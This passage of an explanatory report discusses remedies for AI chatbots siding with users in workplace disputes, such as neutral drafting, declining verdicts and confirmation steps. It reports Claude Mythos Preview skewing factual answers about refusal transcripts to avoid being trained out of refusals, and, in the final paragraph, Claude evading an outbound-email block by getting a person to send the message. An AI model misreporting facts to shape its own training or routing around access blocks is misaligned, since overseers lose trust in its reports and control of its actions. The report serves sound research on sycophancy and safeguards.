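| Asking what the colleague would say | The friend has overlooked his side | She can only guess, or the accused is violent |
| Drafting in neutral terms | Her guesses read like facts | The facts are wrong too |
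| Requiring confirmation before sending | The agent misread what she wanted | She is furious and says yes |

The evidence for asking about the other person is indirect. Mock jurors became more lenient after reading the defendant's own statement, but a user can only guess what the colleague would say. In Cheng and colleagues' study, the critical chatbot raised the other person's perspective more often than the agreeing one did, and its users were more willing to make amends, but its criticism alone may explain that difference. A better test would randomly vary whether a single neutral chatbot asks about the other person.

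Neutral drafting means writing "My name was on the March draft and isn't on the final version; please find out why" instead of "He stole my work". This keeps most of the benefit of complaining and removes much of the harm. If the harm of a mistaken complaint fell from 9 to 3, the required probability that the accusation is true would drop from 75% to 50%, so the friend could get help sooner. No published experiment seems to have tested whether such drafts lead to fairer treatment of the accused. They could backfire, since a personnel manager may trust a measured complaint more than an angry one when both rest on the same guess.

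Researchers have tested a related remedy, letting a model decline to give a verdict, on a different task. Lynch and colleagues had models read 18 transcripts in which Claude refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether Claude had followed its instructions. The correct answer was always no. When Claude Mythos Preview learned that a "no" would help train future models out of such refusals, it answered "yes" 85.6% of the time. When "yes" was the answer that developers would train against, it answered "yes" 16.7% of the time. A system that sides with the friend might likewise let the consequences of its answer affect its view of the facts.

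When Mythos Preview had the option to decline, its wrong answers fell to 4.4%. But the Claude models then mostly declined, and none gave the correct answer. A stricter definition of following instructions worked better for one model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered correctly 92.2% of the time even without the option to decline. "I can't tell from this" is often the right answer to the friend's story, but it wouldn't be if she had uploaded the full version history.

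To judge remedies like these, researchers need to measure how one-sided a reply is. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) offers a graded scale for replies in conversations about conflict, based on how users perceive them. The scale is finer than a yes-or-no score, but users' ratings may miss bias against the colleague, because some users in earlier experiments described an agreeing chatbot as objective.

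Some products already include a confirmation step. OpenAI's dots, for example, have rules that users can set and a separate check before they act. Such checks can catch an agent that misunderstood its user. They protect the colleague less if the friend wants the email sent. Delaying the email until morning might protect him better than a confirmation button she can press immediately.

Blocking an agent's access to outsiders is stricter still, but an agent can get around the block by going through a person. In the simulation with Jenny, the block kept Claude's email from leaving the company, and Claude then found someone who could send the message.
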